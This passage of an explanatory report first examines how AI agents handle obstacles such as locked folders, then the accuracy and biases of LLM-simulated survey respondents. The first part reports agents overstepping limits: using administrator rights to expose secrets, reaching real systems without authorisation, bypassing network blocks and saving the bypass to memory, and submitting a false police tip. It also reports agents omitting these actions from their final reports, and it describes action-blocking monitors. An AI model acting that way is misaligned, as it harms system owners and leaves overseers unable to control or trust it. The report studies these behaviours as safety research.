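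Stated permissions help an agent tell an accidental lock from a deliberate one. A Codex agent's prompt, for example, lists the folders it may change. If the locked folder is on that list, the lock is more likely to be an accident, though someone may have written the list before the administrator set the lock. The agent's ability to remove the lock is much weaker evidence, since administrators often give an account broad rights for convenience.

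The agent can also check who owns the folder and when its settings last changed. If the agent's own script locked the folder ten minutes ago, the agent can safely unlock it. A change from an administrator's account looks deliberate, but automatic updates often run under the same account and are a likely cause of accidental locks.

Whether the agent should stop also depends on what it could undo. It can put the lock back in a second, but it can't recover a file it overwrote before the auditors copied it. It could instead save the report in a different folder and tell the user, which is easy to reverse and leaves the lock alone. In a test like AGNI, that sensible choice would fail if the grader looked for the report only in the original place.

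If someone who knows the answer is available, the agent can ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the lock is deliberate, $H$ the cost of overriding a deliberate lock, and $c$ the cost of interrupting someone. Asking is better than going ahead when

$$pH > c.$$

If an interruption takes five minutes and overriding a deliberate lock leads to a working day of repairs (480 minutes), the agent should ask whenever $p$ is above about 1%. If the repairs would take only ten minutes, it should ask when $p$ is above 50%.

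This assumes that the person reads the question. Someone who gets forty such questions a day, nearly all about harmless accidents, will start to approve them without looking. If that person notices a deliberate lock only with probability $v$, the condition becomes $pvH > c$. With a 2% chance that the lock is deliberate and a day of repairs at stake, asking an attentive person takes five minutes and saves 9.6 on average. If the person misses half of the deliberate locks, asking saves only 4.8 minutes, which is less than it takes. An agent that asks about everything therefore wastes time and makes the person more likely to miss a deliberate lock.

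The agent also has to estimate $p$, and its estimate may be biased towards carrying on. Anthropic found signs of this in September 2026, when it assessed incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the internet open. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that the systems it reached were simulated. Anthropic then showed the same tool outputs, without the preceding task, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. An agent halfway through a job might similarly judge a lock to be accidental because that lets it continue.

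Clearer information makes some models more likely to stop. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An administrator who locks a folder would still do well to leave a note in it explaining why.

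### How agents respond to ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave when they encounter an error and nobody is trying to trick them. They ran agents in containers that simulate seven errors. Four are local: a missing file, a missing software package, a file the agent has no permission to read, and a protected file that requires administrator rights. Three occur on the web: a page that does not exist, a page that arrives incomplete, and a site that refuses further requests. The tasks are mundane, such as summarising a file in one line for a meeting, and each also has a version without the error.

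Most runs used GPT-5, in four harnesses. Smaller batches used GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. A language model graded the runs for 13 kinds of behaviour, including searches far outside the task, changes to access settings, unrequested contact with strangers and false reports of success. Jha and colleagues call such unsafe or harmful behaviour an "accidental meltdown". *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" differently, to mean a collapse into incoherent loops, whereas the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* were often quite coherent.

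Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. In their final messages, the agents disclosed only about half of these behaviours and left out 41% of the ones they had carried out successfully. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same grading method found just three problem behaviours, two of them low-severity, so the errors clearly prompted the behaviour.

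The 65% total is too high to serve as an estimate of how often agents did something their users would have forbidden, because it includes runs in which an agent planned something but never attempted it, or only made a suggestion to the user. The test most like the read-only folder involves a file that the agent may not read, on a system where it can obtain administrator rights without a password. Over 72 runs with GPT-5, the grader recorded 22 cases in which the agent used, tried or looked into elevated rights, and eight in which it changed access settings or tried to. The most common entry, with 42 cases, was a suggestion or request that the user loosen or bypass the protection. Some of these are what a careful agent ought to do, since a suggestion leaves the decision with the user.

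In other cases, the agent more clearly should have stopped. One agent was refused access to a file, discovered that it had administrator rights, and used them to print the value it was after along with many unrelated secrets, including the researchers' own key for OpenAI's models. In a trial before the main study, an agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website, then read every text file in that person's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known set of safety test questions, some of them about biological weapons. The agent's OpenAI account was blocked, and the incident eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

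AGNI and *Agent Meltdowns* could score the same action in opposite ways. An agent that restores write access to a folder passes AGNI, but *Agent Meltdowns* would probably rate the action as high severity, as it does successful changes to a protected resource's access settings. Neither test has a user who can answer questions, so neither shows whether an agent knows when to ask.

### Claude's actions on real websites

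Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described similar behaviour outside a laboratory container. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it reached data behind an access token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, or submitted a sensitive form on a real site. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

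Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this means that Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), the company still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. Rijo adds that Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs that contained one, so the cases show that the behaviour happens on real websites but not how often.

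On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was following an instruction to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form for tips, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The tip was recorded as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They replied in a statement that "unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers", and that technology companies must take all the steps necessary to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

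This case differs from the read-only folder because nothing blocked the agent. Anyone could use the form, so a rule to stop at every obstacle would not have prevented the false tip. The agent needed to recognise from the purpose of the page that an invented entry could waste investigators' time, and that it could not withdraw the entry after sending it. The people who designed the exercise share responsibility because they had told a model to try things out on other people's pages.

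### Whether more capable agents are safer

More capable agents can be better at working out what is going on in unfamiliar situations. In AGNI, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the cause of a change much more often than Grok-4.20 did. But greater capability does not necessarily make an agent safer, because an agent that keeps trying where a weaker one would give up finishes more tasks and also has more opportunities to overstep.

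Jha and colleagues found some support for this worry. Five of their 13 behaviours became steadily more frequent from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These were searching local files, searching the web, reading local files outside the task, getting around limits on remote access, and weakening the security of connections. The other eight did not rise steadily. More reasoning effort did not reduce meltdowns. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is limited, because most models had only 84 runs with errors in each harness.

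A small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 better isolates the effect of persistence. Jha and colleagues ran 40 attempts in the ordinary way and 40 in a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated goal. Medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 to 52, and those the agent carried out successfully rose from 26 to 35. Both conditions used the same model, so greater capability can't explain the increase.

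In one of the persistent runs, the agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed and learned that the network was blocking its route. It stopped and recorded what it had found, which was close to a safe failure. The persistent mode then made it continue. It got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. In its final message, it mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

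There is also evidence that newer models can be safer. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time in one set of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Opus 4.8 disclosed more of its behaviour than the other models, leaving out 32% of the medium- and high-severity cases.

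These improvements probably owe more to training than to capability. A more capable agent can do more about an obstacle, but whether it stops seems to depend on what its training rewarded. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments reduced the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident, and found that adding training aimed at good behaviour reduced it further. Mythos 5 was highly capable, yet it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its usual security safeguards were off for those runs.

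### Stopping an agent from outside

An organisation can also stop the agent itself, most simply by limiting the number of steps. In *Agent Meltdowns*, errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were longer still, so a limit would cut many of them short. But in a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that such a limit prevented meltdowns but also left far fewer tasks completed, because in many long runs the agent is legitimately solving a problem.

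A more selective method is to check each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the earlier incidents, the ones that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

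For the read-only folder, the equivalent is to run the agent from an account that can't change permissions. The agent then can't remove a deliberate lock, whatever it concludes about it. But it can't remove an accidental lock either, so a person has to, which could mean several interruptions a day on a badly maintained system.

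## Accuracy of simulated people on unfamiliar questions

A simulated agent usually answers an unfamiliar question without any signal like the error message a task agent gets when it tries to open a locked folder. The person running the simulation therefore has to judge whether the question was too unfamiliar for the answer to be reliable.

### What makes a question unfamiliar

A question can lie outside a model's training distribution because nobody has asked it before, or because it is about an event after training ended, people who have left little text behind, or a policy that no government has tried.

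Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published a series of tests of synthetic samples. In the first, from 2025, GPT-4o-mini simulated 1,500 real respondents. One new question asked whether to limit local zoning rules to let builders put up more homes. According to a later report by Morris and colleagues, the model's most common answer differed from that of the real respondents. The model also overstated support for both sides and gave almost no "don't know" answers.

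In that later test, the 12.8-point miss was on a question about the American military operation in Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the backbone model was trained. The question described the airstrikes and the capture of President Maduro, so the agents had the basic facts. But it asked how much each respondent had heard about these events, which depends on news coverage the model had never seen.

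There is less evidence about little-documented populations. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 319 published field experiments. It was correct about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies outside the West and on studies of gender.

Simulated people can answer a newly worded question accurately when their prompts include facts that predict the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), GPT-5.2 played 2,000 American adults and answered 52 single-answer questions, many of them submitted by other researchers. The average error was 14.5 percentage points (12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care). One of the best results, an error of 3.8 points, was for a question about whether people would visit a hypothetical theme park called "Trump Land". Few pollsters are likely to have asked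 this before, but each agent's prompt included the person's 2024 vote, which strongly predicts the answer. A question about personal experience of inadequate medical care had an error of 30 points. People of the same age, income and party have had very different experiences with doctors, and the prompts contained no information about those experiences.

### Recall and prediction

A model can match a poll by *recall*, when its training included that poll's result or a very similar one, or by *prediction*, when it infers the answer from patterns in other material. Only prediction is useful for a question nobody has asked. Users can't tell which one produced an answer, even by testing the model on past polls, because the output looks the same.

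As early as 2023, *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* recommended that neither the prompt nor the training data contain results from the experiment being simulated. It acknowledged that this is hard to enforce when another company has trained the model on a very large amount of text.

The cleanest solution is to use outcomes that don't exist yet. The researcher generates the simulated answers, saves them unchanged and waits for the real result. Unpublished results from before the model was trained work nearly as well, provided they stayed private.

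Another approach is to change a fact in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a researcher tells the model what share of a country's people are willing to pay for climate action, then asks how large people in that country think the share is. If the researcher halves the figure and the answer stays the same, the model may be repeating a number it remembers. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) used similar altered inputs, along with separate memorisation checks, in a study of 125 countries.

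Even predicting a future result can be too easy a test. If a president's approval has stood near 40% for a year, a model that repeats the old figure will do well on next month's poll. The simulation should therefore beat a simple alternative, such as assuming the next poll will match the last one published.

### Experiments and product tests

The strongest evidence for the accuracy of simulated people comes from survey experiments. Typically, one random group reads a message, another does not, and the difference between their later answers is the treatment effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 such experiments, all preregistered and with nationally representative US samples, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 answered as a sample of Americans in each condition. The simulated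 effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

Anthis and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that GPT-4 predicted "91% of the variation" in effects after an adjustment for measurement error. The share of variation a prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 72%. The 91% appears to be the adjusted correlation, 0.91, which would correspond to 83%.

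The team's final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with slightly different totals (469 effects and 119,330 participants). Correlations stayed high for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have been repeating their results. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

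Those unpublished experiments were still of a familiar type: text-based American survey experiments. The test therefore rules out recall of the answers, but it doesn't show what happens when the whole situation is new.

The predicted effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote a commentary on the study. Predictions can be too large and still correlate perfectly with the real effects, as when three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6. Those predictions would be good enough for choosing the best message, but not for a pilot study meant to determine how many participants an experiment needs. That number is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a researcher who plans around a doubled effect will recruit a quarter of the people required.

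*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), an earlier study of 154 psychology experiments, found much the same. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size. The experiments had appeared in leading journals, so GPT-4 may have reproduced some of the results from memory.

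*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) reports a favourable result from market research. The researchers, who worked at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. When GPT-4o was asked for a number directly, it nearly always chose 3, while most real people chose 4 or 5. The researchers instead had it write a sentence about its interest in the product. Software then compared the meaning of that sentence with five reference statements, one for each rating, and gave each rating a probability based on how close its statement was.

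The study's main result is that this method reached 90% of human test-retest reliability. The researchers repeatedly split each human panel in half and measured how well the two halves' average product scores correlated. They then divided the correlation between synthetic and human scores by the correlation between the halves. If the halves correlate at 0.80 and the simulation correlates with people at 0.72, the result is 90%. This doesn't mean that the model got 90% of answers right or predicted 90% of sales. The surveys recorded what people said they might buy, and the researchers didn't check what those people actually bought.

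A synthetic panel can closely match the overall distribution of human ratings and still mislead. When Maier and colleagues removed age, income and other personal details from the prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced ratings with nearly the same distribution as the human ones and the same average of 4.0. But its score on the reliability measure fell from 92% to 50%, meaning it had become much worse at telling good products from bad ones. Real people had rated all the products much alike (the averages varied by only about 0.1), so a model could match the distribution by giving every product similarly favorable ratings.

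The simulation did capture real information about the products. A conventional statistical model, trained on half of the surveys using respondents' traits and each product's broad features, reached 65% on the other half, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. It is less clear how well this carries over to other products. The researchers tuned the reference statements by hand on these same 57 surveys (Popular AI, 2026, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*). In Verasight's own tests, simulated respondents did much worse on product and brand questions than on political ones.

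### Polls and elections

Simulations have been less accurate on polls than on experiments, which may be partly because errors shared by both groups in an experiment cancel out. If the simulated people are six points too favourable in both groups, the difference between the groups is still correct. A poll reports the level itself, so its result would be off by the full six points.

In 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 real interviews, to give each one a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability that each person would choose each answer. Over 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points. To estimate how much error an ordinary poll would have, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 respondents from their own interviews and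 measured how far each sample's results were from those of the full set. The simulation's error was close to this level on presidential approval and the congressional vote, but well above it on most other questions.

The agents could have done well on those two questions without recalling any poll, because their prompts included party, ideology and past vote, which together account for over 95% of the variation in answers. Opinion presumably also followed party lines on whether the military operation in Iran, also recent news, was a good use of taxpayers' money, which would explain why that question had an error of only 4.6 points. The error was 11.0 points on the federal budget question, where respondents had to weigh tax cuts against social spending.

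When the researchers added current news to the prompts to help with questions about recent events, most answers got worse, because the agents treated the news summary as an instruction and converged on it. Upgrading the model didn't reliably help either. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, a version with GPT-5 and more information about each person was still off by 11.3 points on immigration opinion.

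Verasight has a commercial stake, and it chose the questions and built the simulations itself. But its reports describe their methods in detail and include the simulations' successes, and Pew's 2026 comparison also found that synthetic respondents performed poorly overall. A competitor could resolve some of the doubt by publishing its own predictions before the real results come in.

Verasight did this itself for the 2026 Senate elections, freezing its forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote. This was a real test of prediction, since no model could have read the results. The synthetic forecasts, with their typical error of 8.3 points against 6.4 for the polling averages, called nine winners correctly, and the averages called ten. The forecasts leaned 5.7 points too Republican on average, and the polls 3.8. If we take out each method's average lean, the remaining errors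 are

$$\sqrt{8.3^2-5.7^2}\approx 6.0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{6.4^2-3.8^2}\approx 5.1$$

points, so much of the simulation's disadvantage came from a lean in one direction across the country. Fourteen races in a single year are too few to say whether that lean would recur. Elections are also close to the best case for a simulation, because votes follow party so closely.

### The order of the facts

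Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found that estimates of public opinion can change when the same information appears in a different order in the prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo descriptions of 200 real survey respondents and 30 policy questions from 2021, and repeated this 100 times with each person's traits in a random order. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest estimates of public support were at least ten percentage points apart. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

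These are the extremes of 100 attempts. The standard deviation was between 1.3 and 4 points, depending on the question, and random token choice may account for some of that variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may vary less. But newer models were not clearly more accurate in the same study, where Gemini 3 Flash missed the real level of support by 9.0 points on average and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash by 8.2.

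Researchers studying a familiar question can compare the results of several orderings with published polls and keep the ordering that fits. They have no polls to check against when the question is unfamiliar, and if they run only one ordering, they won't learn that another would have given a different answer.

### Why more agents do not help

A survey of real people gets more precise as it grows, because chance differences between respondents average out. Adding simulated people also reduces chance error, but it does not reduce *simulation bias*, a systematic difference between simulated and real people that comes from the model, the prompt or the data used to build the agents.

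Let $p$ be the share of people who would choose an answer, $b$ the simulation bias and $n$ the number of agents. If each agent gives one answer and their random errors are independent, the typical error of the result is about

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. The table shows what happens when $p$ is 50% and the bias is six points.

| Agents | Chance error alone | Total error |
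|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

A random sample of about 70 real people who all answered honestly would also have a typical error of six points, so it would be about as accurate as a million biased agents.

The large sample can mislead more than the small one because its margin of error looks reassuring. With 5,000 agents, the usual formula gives a margin of plus or minus 1.4 points, but this covers only chance error, and the true figure is six points away.

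When Morris and colleagues increased the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7, while the computing cost rose tenfold. Combining GPT and Claude models also left the error essentially unchanged, which suggests that models from different companies share many of the same biases.

Human polls also have biases, such as their Republican lean in the Senate races. Only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts, and those who do may differ from those who don't. It is therefore fairer to compare a simulation and a real poll by their biases than by their sample sizes.

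### Policies nobody has tried

Anthis and colleagues list generalization, meaning accuracy beyond what researchers have already studied, as one of five challenges for simulated people. They argue that all five are tractable and point out that most studies have used only a few of the available methods. Researchers could give agents richer material than a list of demographic traits, or train models on data from past experiments. They could also develop theories of when simulations work, test them and revise them as models improve. According to Stanford University (2025), Anthis thought one more year of such work could bring substantial improvements.

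Having the model reason through each person's profile before answering has since cut the error in Verasight's system from about 8.0 points to 6.7. But the system is still most accurate on the questions pollsters ask most often. Verasight prompts existing models, so its results don't show what specialised training could do.

The harder objection is that researchers can only improve predictions they can check, and an untried policy has no results to check them against. Suppose a city is considering its first charge for driving into the centre. Officials who want to know whether residents support the idea can ask them now. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that a poll gathers new data, while a synthetic sample only predicts what the poll would find.

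Officials may also want to know how many people would stop driving. The city will have no data on that until the charge begins, and asking residents can only partly make up for this, because people are often wrong about what they will do. A simulation would be most valuable for this question, but its errors are also hardest to detect here.

Researchers can still do some testing despite this objection. Other cities have introduced charges, and a researcher could simulate one that starts after the model's training ends, record the prediction in advance and compare it with the traffic counts a year later. Success in several cities would be a good reason to trust the method in a similar city, but a weaker reason to trust it on a policy with no close precedent, such as a personal carbon ration. Researchers could not work out how much weaker from the method's scores on past cases.

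How much this matters depends on what the officials do with the output. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploratory uses of simulations from others, and sets out the assumptions required for each way of drawing conclusions about people. If simulated residents mention that night-shift nurses have no bus home, officials can check the timetable. If the simulation predicts that 18% of drivers will switch to the bus, officials can't look up whether that is right, and a city that buys buses based on that figure is assuming that the model's errors will be similar to its errors on past cases.

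## How simulated people misrepresent individuals and groups

So far, simulation bias has meant an error in a single percentage, such as the share of people who support a policy. Researchers also use simulated people to estimate how much people disagree, how far the young differ from the old, and which opinions go together. Each of these quantities can have its own bias. For any quantity $T$ that a researcher could calculate from a set of answers, the bias is

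$$b_T = T_{\text{simulated}} - T_{\text{real}},$$

where $T_{\text{simulated}}$ is the value the simulation would settle on with an unlimited number of agents. A simulation can have no bias in its averages and a large one in its spread.

### Prejudiced people and biased simulations

Bias here means inaccuracy, not prejudice in the people being simulated. Suppose that 30% of a city's landlords would turn down a tenant with a foreign-sounding name. A simulation in which 30% of landlords do so is accurate on this point, even if the transcripts are unpleasant to read. If only 5% of the simulated landlords do so, the simulation is biased, and a housing officer who relied on it would underestimate the problem. This error could realistically happen, since developers train their models to avoid offensive output.

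Anthis and colleagues draw a related distinction between simulating people who hold stereotypes and simulating people stereotypically. If most real people picture a man when they hear "executive", most simulated people should too, because the stereotype is part of what the researcher wants to reproduce. But a simulation that makes every pharmacist careful, softly spoken and fond of rules misrepresents pharmacists.

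A simulation can get the total for a group right and still misrepresent the individuals in it. The landlord simulation might produce the correct 30% but make every prejudiced landlord an old man from the countryside. Anyone who used it to decide which landlords to inspect would then miss the prejudiced landlords who don't fit that description.

Bias is harder to judge when people don't admit what they do. Suppose 30% of the landlords turn such tenants down, but only 10% would say so in a survey. The researcher has to decide whether the simulation should reproduce the landlords' answers or their conduct before anyone can say whether it is biased. Most studies use survey answers as the standard, so they count a simulation as accurate when it reproduces people's evasions along with their opinions.

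### Averages that are wrong for each group

The simplest distortion is a shifted average, in which simulated people are on the whole more favourable or less favourable than real ones. A shift in the topline, the result for the whole population, is a weighted sum of the shifts in the groups that make it up:

$$b_{\text{topline}} = \sum_g w_g\, b_g,$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $b_g$ is the error for that group. Errors in opposite directions cancel. If a simulation overstates support for a policy by ten points among Democrats and understates it by ten among an equal number of Republicans, the topline is exactly right.

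Errors for a small group also barely affect the overall result. If a group makes up 12% of the population and the simulation is off by 20 points only for that group, the overall result moves by 2.4 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so comparing the simulation's overall result with a poll's could easily miss the problem.

For this reason, an accurate overall result is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate for any particular group. Morris and colleagues found that their synthetic samples came close to real polls on a few prominent political questions but failed systematically when the results were broken down by group. The digital twins that Chapekis, Smith and colleagues tested for Pew did poorly overall and worse for Republicans and Black adults. These findings matter most to the people with the strongest reason to use a simulation.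 A campaign can get the national figure from published polls, but it may be unable to afford to survey 1,000 members of a small group.

### Too little variety within groups and too much between them

*Variance compression* means simulated answers vary less than real people's answers. *Exaggerated group differences* means the averages of two simulated groups are further apart than those of the real groups. The two often occur together, and each can partly hide the other.

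Suppose two equally large groups rate a policy from 0 to 10. Statisticians measure how much the ratings vary with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and they can split it into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two group averages, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each group, which is the same for both. The figures below are invented.

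| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 4 and 6 | 3 and 7 |
| Overall average | 5 | 5 |
| Spread within each group | 2 | 0.5 |
| Variance within groups | 4 | 0.25 |
| Variance between groups | 1 | 4 |
| Total variance | 5 | 4.25 |
| Share of variance between groups | 20% | 94% |

The real groups overlap a great deal, but the simulated ones hardly overlap at all. A researcher who checked only the overall average and the total variance would probably miss this, because the average is correct and the variance is only 15% too low. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the less favourable group gives the higher rating about 24% of the time among real people and almost never in the simulation.

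Someone reading the simulated answers would conclude that the policy divides the public into two camps, when most of the real disagreement is within each group. A researcher who used the simulation to plan a survey of real people would also recruit too few participants, because the number needed to detect a difference between the groups is proportional to $\sigma^2/(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$, which is 64 times smaller in the simulation.

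On yes-or-no questions, compressed variance means that simulated people answer almost unanimously. When a share $p$ of a group says yes, the variance of its answers is $p(1-p)$. If 70% of a real group says yes and 97% of the simulated group does, the variance falls 86%, from 0.21 to 0.03.

In their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Chapekis, Smith and colleagues report that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and to portray some responses as nearly universal. This result carries some weight because the study compared the synthetic respondents with high-quality polls and used digital twins, which were given more information than a line of demographic traits.

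Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) reported an early version of the same finding in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* They gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, personas drawn from the 2016 and 2020 rounds of the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. Each simulated person rated 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to those of the real respondents, but the simulated ratings varied less.

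Bisbee and colleagues then fitted the same regression to the real and the simulated answers to see how ratings depended on respondents' traits. Each coefficient estimates how much the rating changes with one trait, such as age, when the others stay the same. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online summary of this literature, 48% of the coefficients were wrong. In 32% of those cases, the sign was also reversed, so a trait that went with warmer feelings among real people went with colder ones in the simulation. A study based on the simulated data could therefore have reported accurate averages but drawn the opposite conclusion about who likes whom.

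The same prompt also gave significantly different results three months later, because OpenAI had changed the model. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and we can infer little about current models from its coefficients. The lesson about method is less dated, since Pew's much newer simulation also made groups look more different than they are.

Compression affects what simulated people write as well as the options they choose. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. When they repeatedly asked a model to answer as a member of one group, its free-text answers varied less than those of the group's real members. They call this *flattening* and consider it harmful beyond the loss of accuracy, because others have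 long treated members of marginalised groups as interchangeable.

### Opinions that fit together too well

People's opinions don't always fit together neatly. Someone may want lower taxes and a larger state pension, or oppose immigration in general but want a visa for a neighbour. Political scientists use *constraint* to mean how well one opinion predicts another. A simulation can match a population's overall answers to each question and still have too much constraint.

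The invented groups above show how this can happen. Suppose the researcher asks a second question with the same group averages and spreads, and the answers to the two questions are unrelated within each group. The correlation between the questions then equals the share of variance between groups, which is 0.20 for the real people and 0.94 for the simulated ones. Anyone who knows a simulated person's answer to one question can therefore predict their answer to the other quite accurately.

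Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, looked for distortions of this sort across 28 models. They gave the models demographic personas, asked 52 questions about attitudes, and compared the answers with the 2024 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans. One of their measures of constraint is the share of all variation that a single underlying dimension can account for. If $k$ questions all have the same positive correlation $\rho$ with one another, that share is

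$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

With 52 questions, a single dimension explains about 22% of the variation in answers if the correlation between questions is 0.20, and 94% if it is 0.94. At 0.20, people hold many combinations of views, while at 0.94 a person's place on a line from left to right almost determines their whole outlook. Barrie and Cerina conclude that synthetic personas distort the structure of real belief systems.

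*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) gave models the profiles of people from three online surveys and asked whether these people would believe and share false claims. The simulated answers roughly matched the distribution of real answers, but they overstated the link between believing a claim and sharing it. They also relied too heavily on people's attitudes and largely ignored their personal networks (the people they know and talk to).

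Real people sometimes share a story because it is funny, even if they doubt it, and often believe stories they don't share. A social media company that relied on the simulation might spend its whole budget correcting false beliefs. It would have little reason to look at the friends people get their stories from, because those friends hardly matter in the simulation.

High constraint also makes simulated data look better than real data. In the misinformation study, the regressions explained more of the variation in simulated answers than in human ones, because the simulated answers lacked the accidents and inconsistencies that make real people hard to predict. Researchers usually take a higher share of explained variation as a sign that they have found the important causes.

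### Too agreeable and too rational

*Excessive agreeableness* is a tendency to accept whatever a question proposes more often than real people would. A researcher can detect it by asking two opposite questions. Suppose 58% of real residents agree that their city should allow more building, and 50% of a similar group agree that it should allow less. The total is 108%, so some people must agree with whichever statement they are given, a habit survey researchers have known about for decades. Suppose the figures for simulated residents are 75% and 60%, for a total of 135%. An accurate simulation would reproduce the human habit, so the simulation bias is only the extra 27 points.

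Simulated people who tend to agree are especially misleading when the person asking has something to sell. A company that asks simulated customers whether they would use a new app may get enthusiastic answers about every app it describes.

The evidence that simulated people agree too readily is less consistent than the evidence that their answers vary too little. Anthis and colleagues list sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user, as one of the main challenges for simulations. But in product tests by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4o's direct ratings were less favorable than real people's. The effect probably depends on the model and on how the researcher phrases the question, so it is worth testing for it with reversed questions each time.

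*Excessive rationality* means that simulated people know more, reason better or follow their own interests more consistently than the people they represent. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who reasoned perfectly and expected the same of one another would all pick 0, but real players don't. If real players' average is 36, the number to aim for is 24, but a simulation of perfect reasoners would predict 0 for both.

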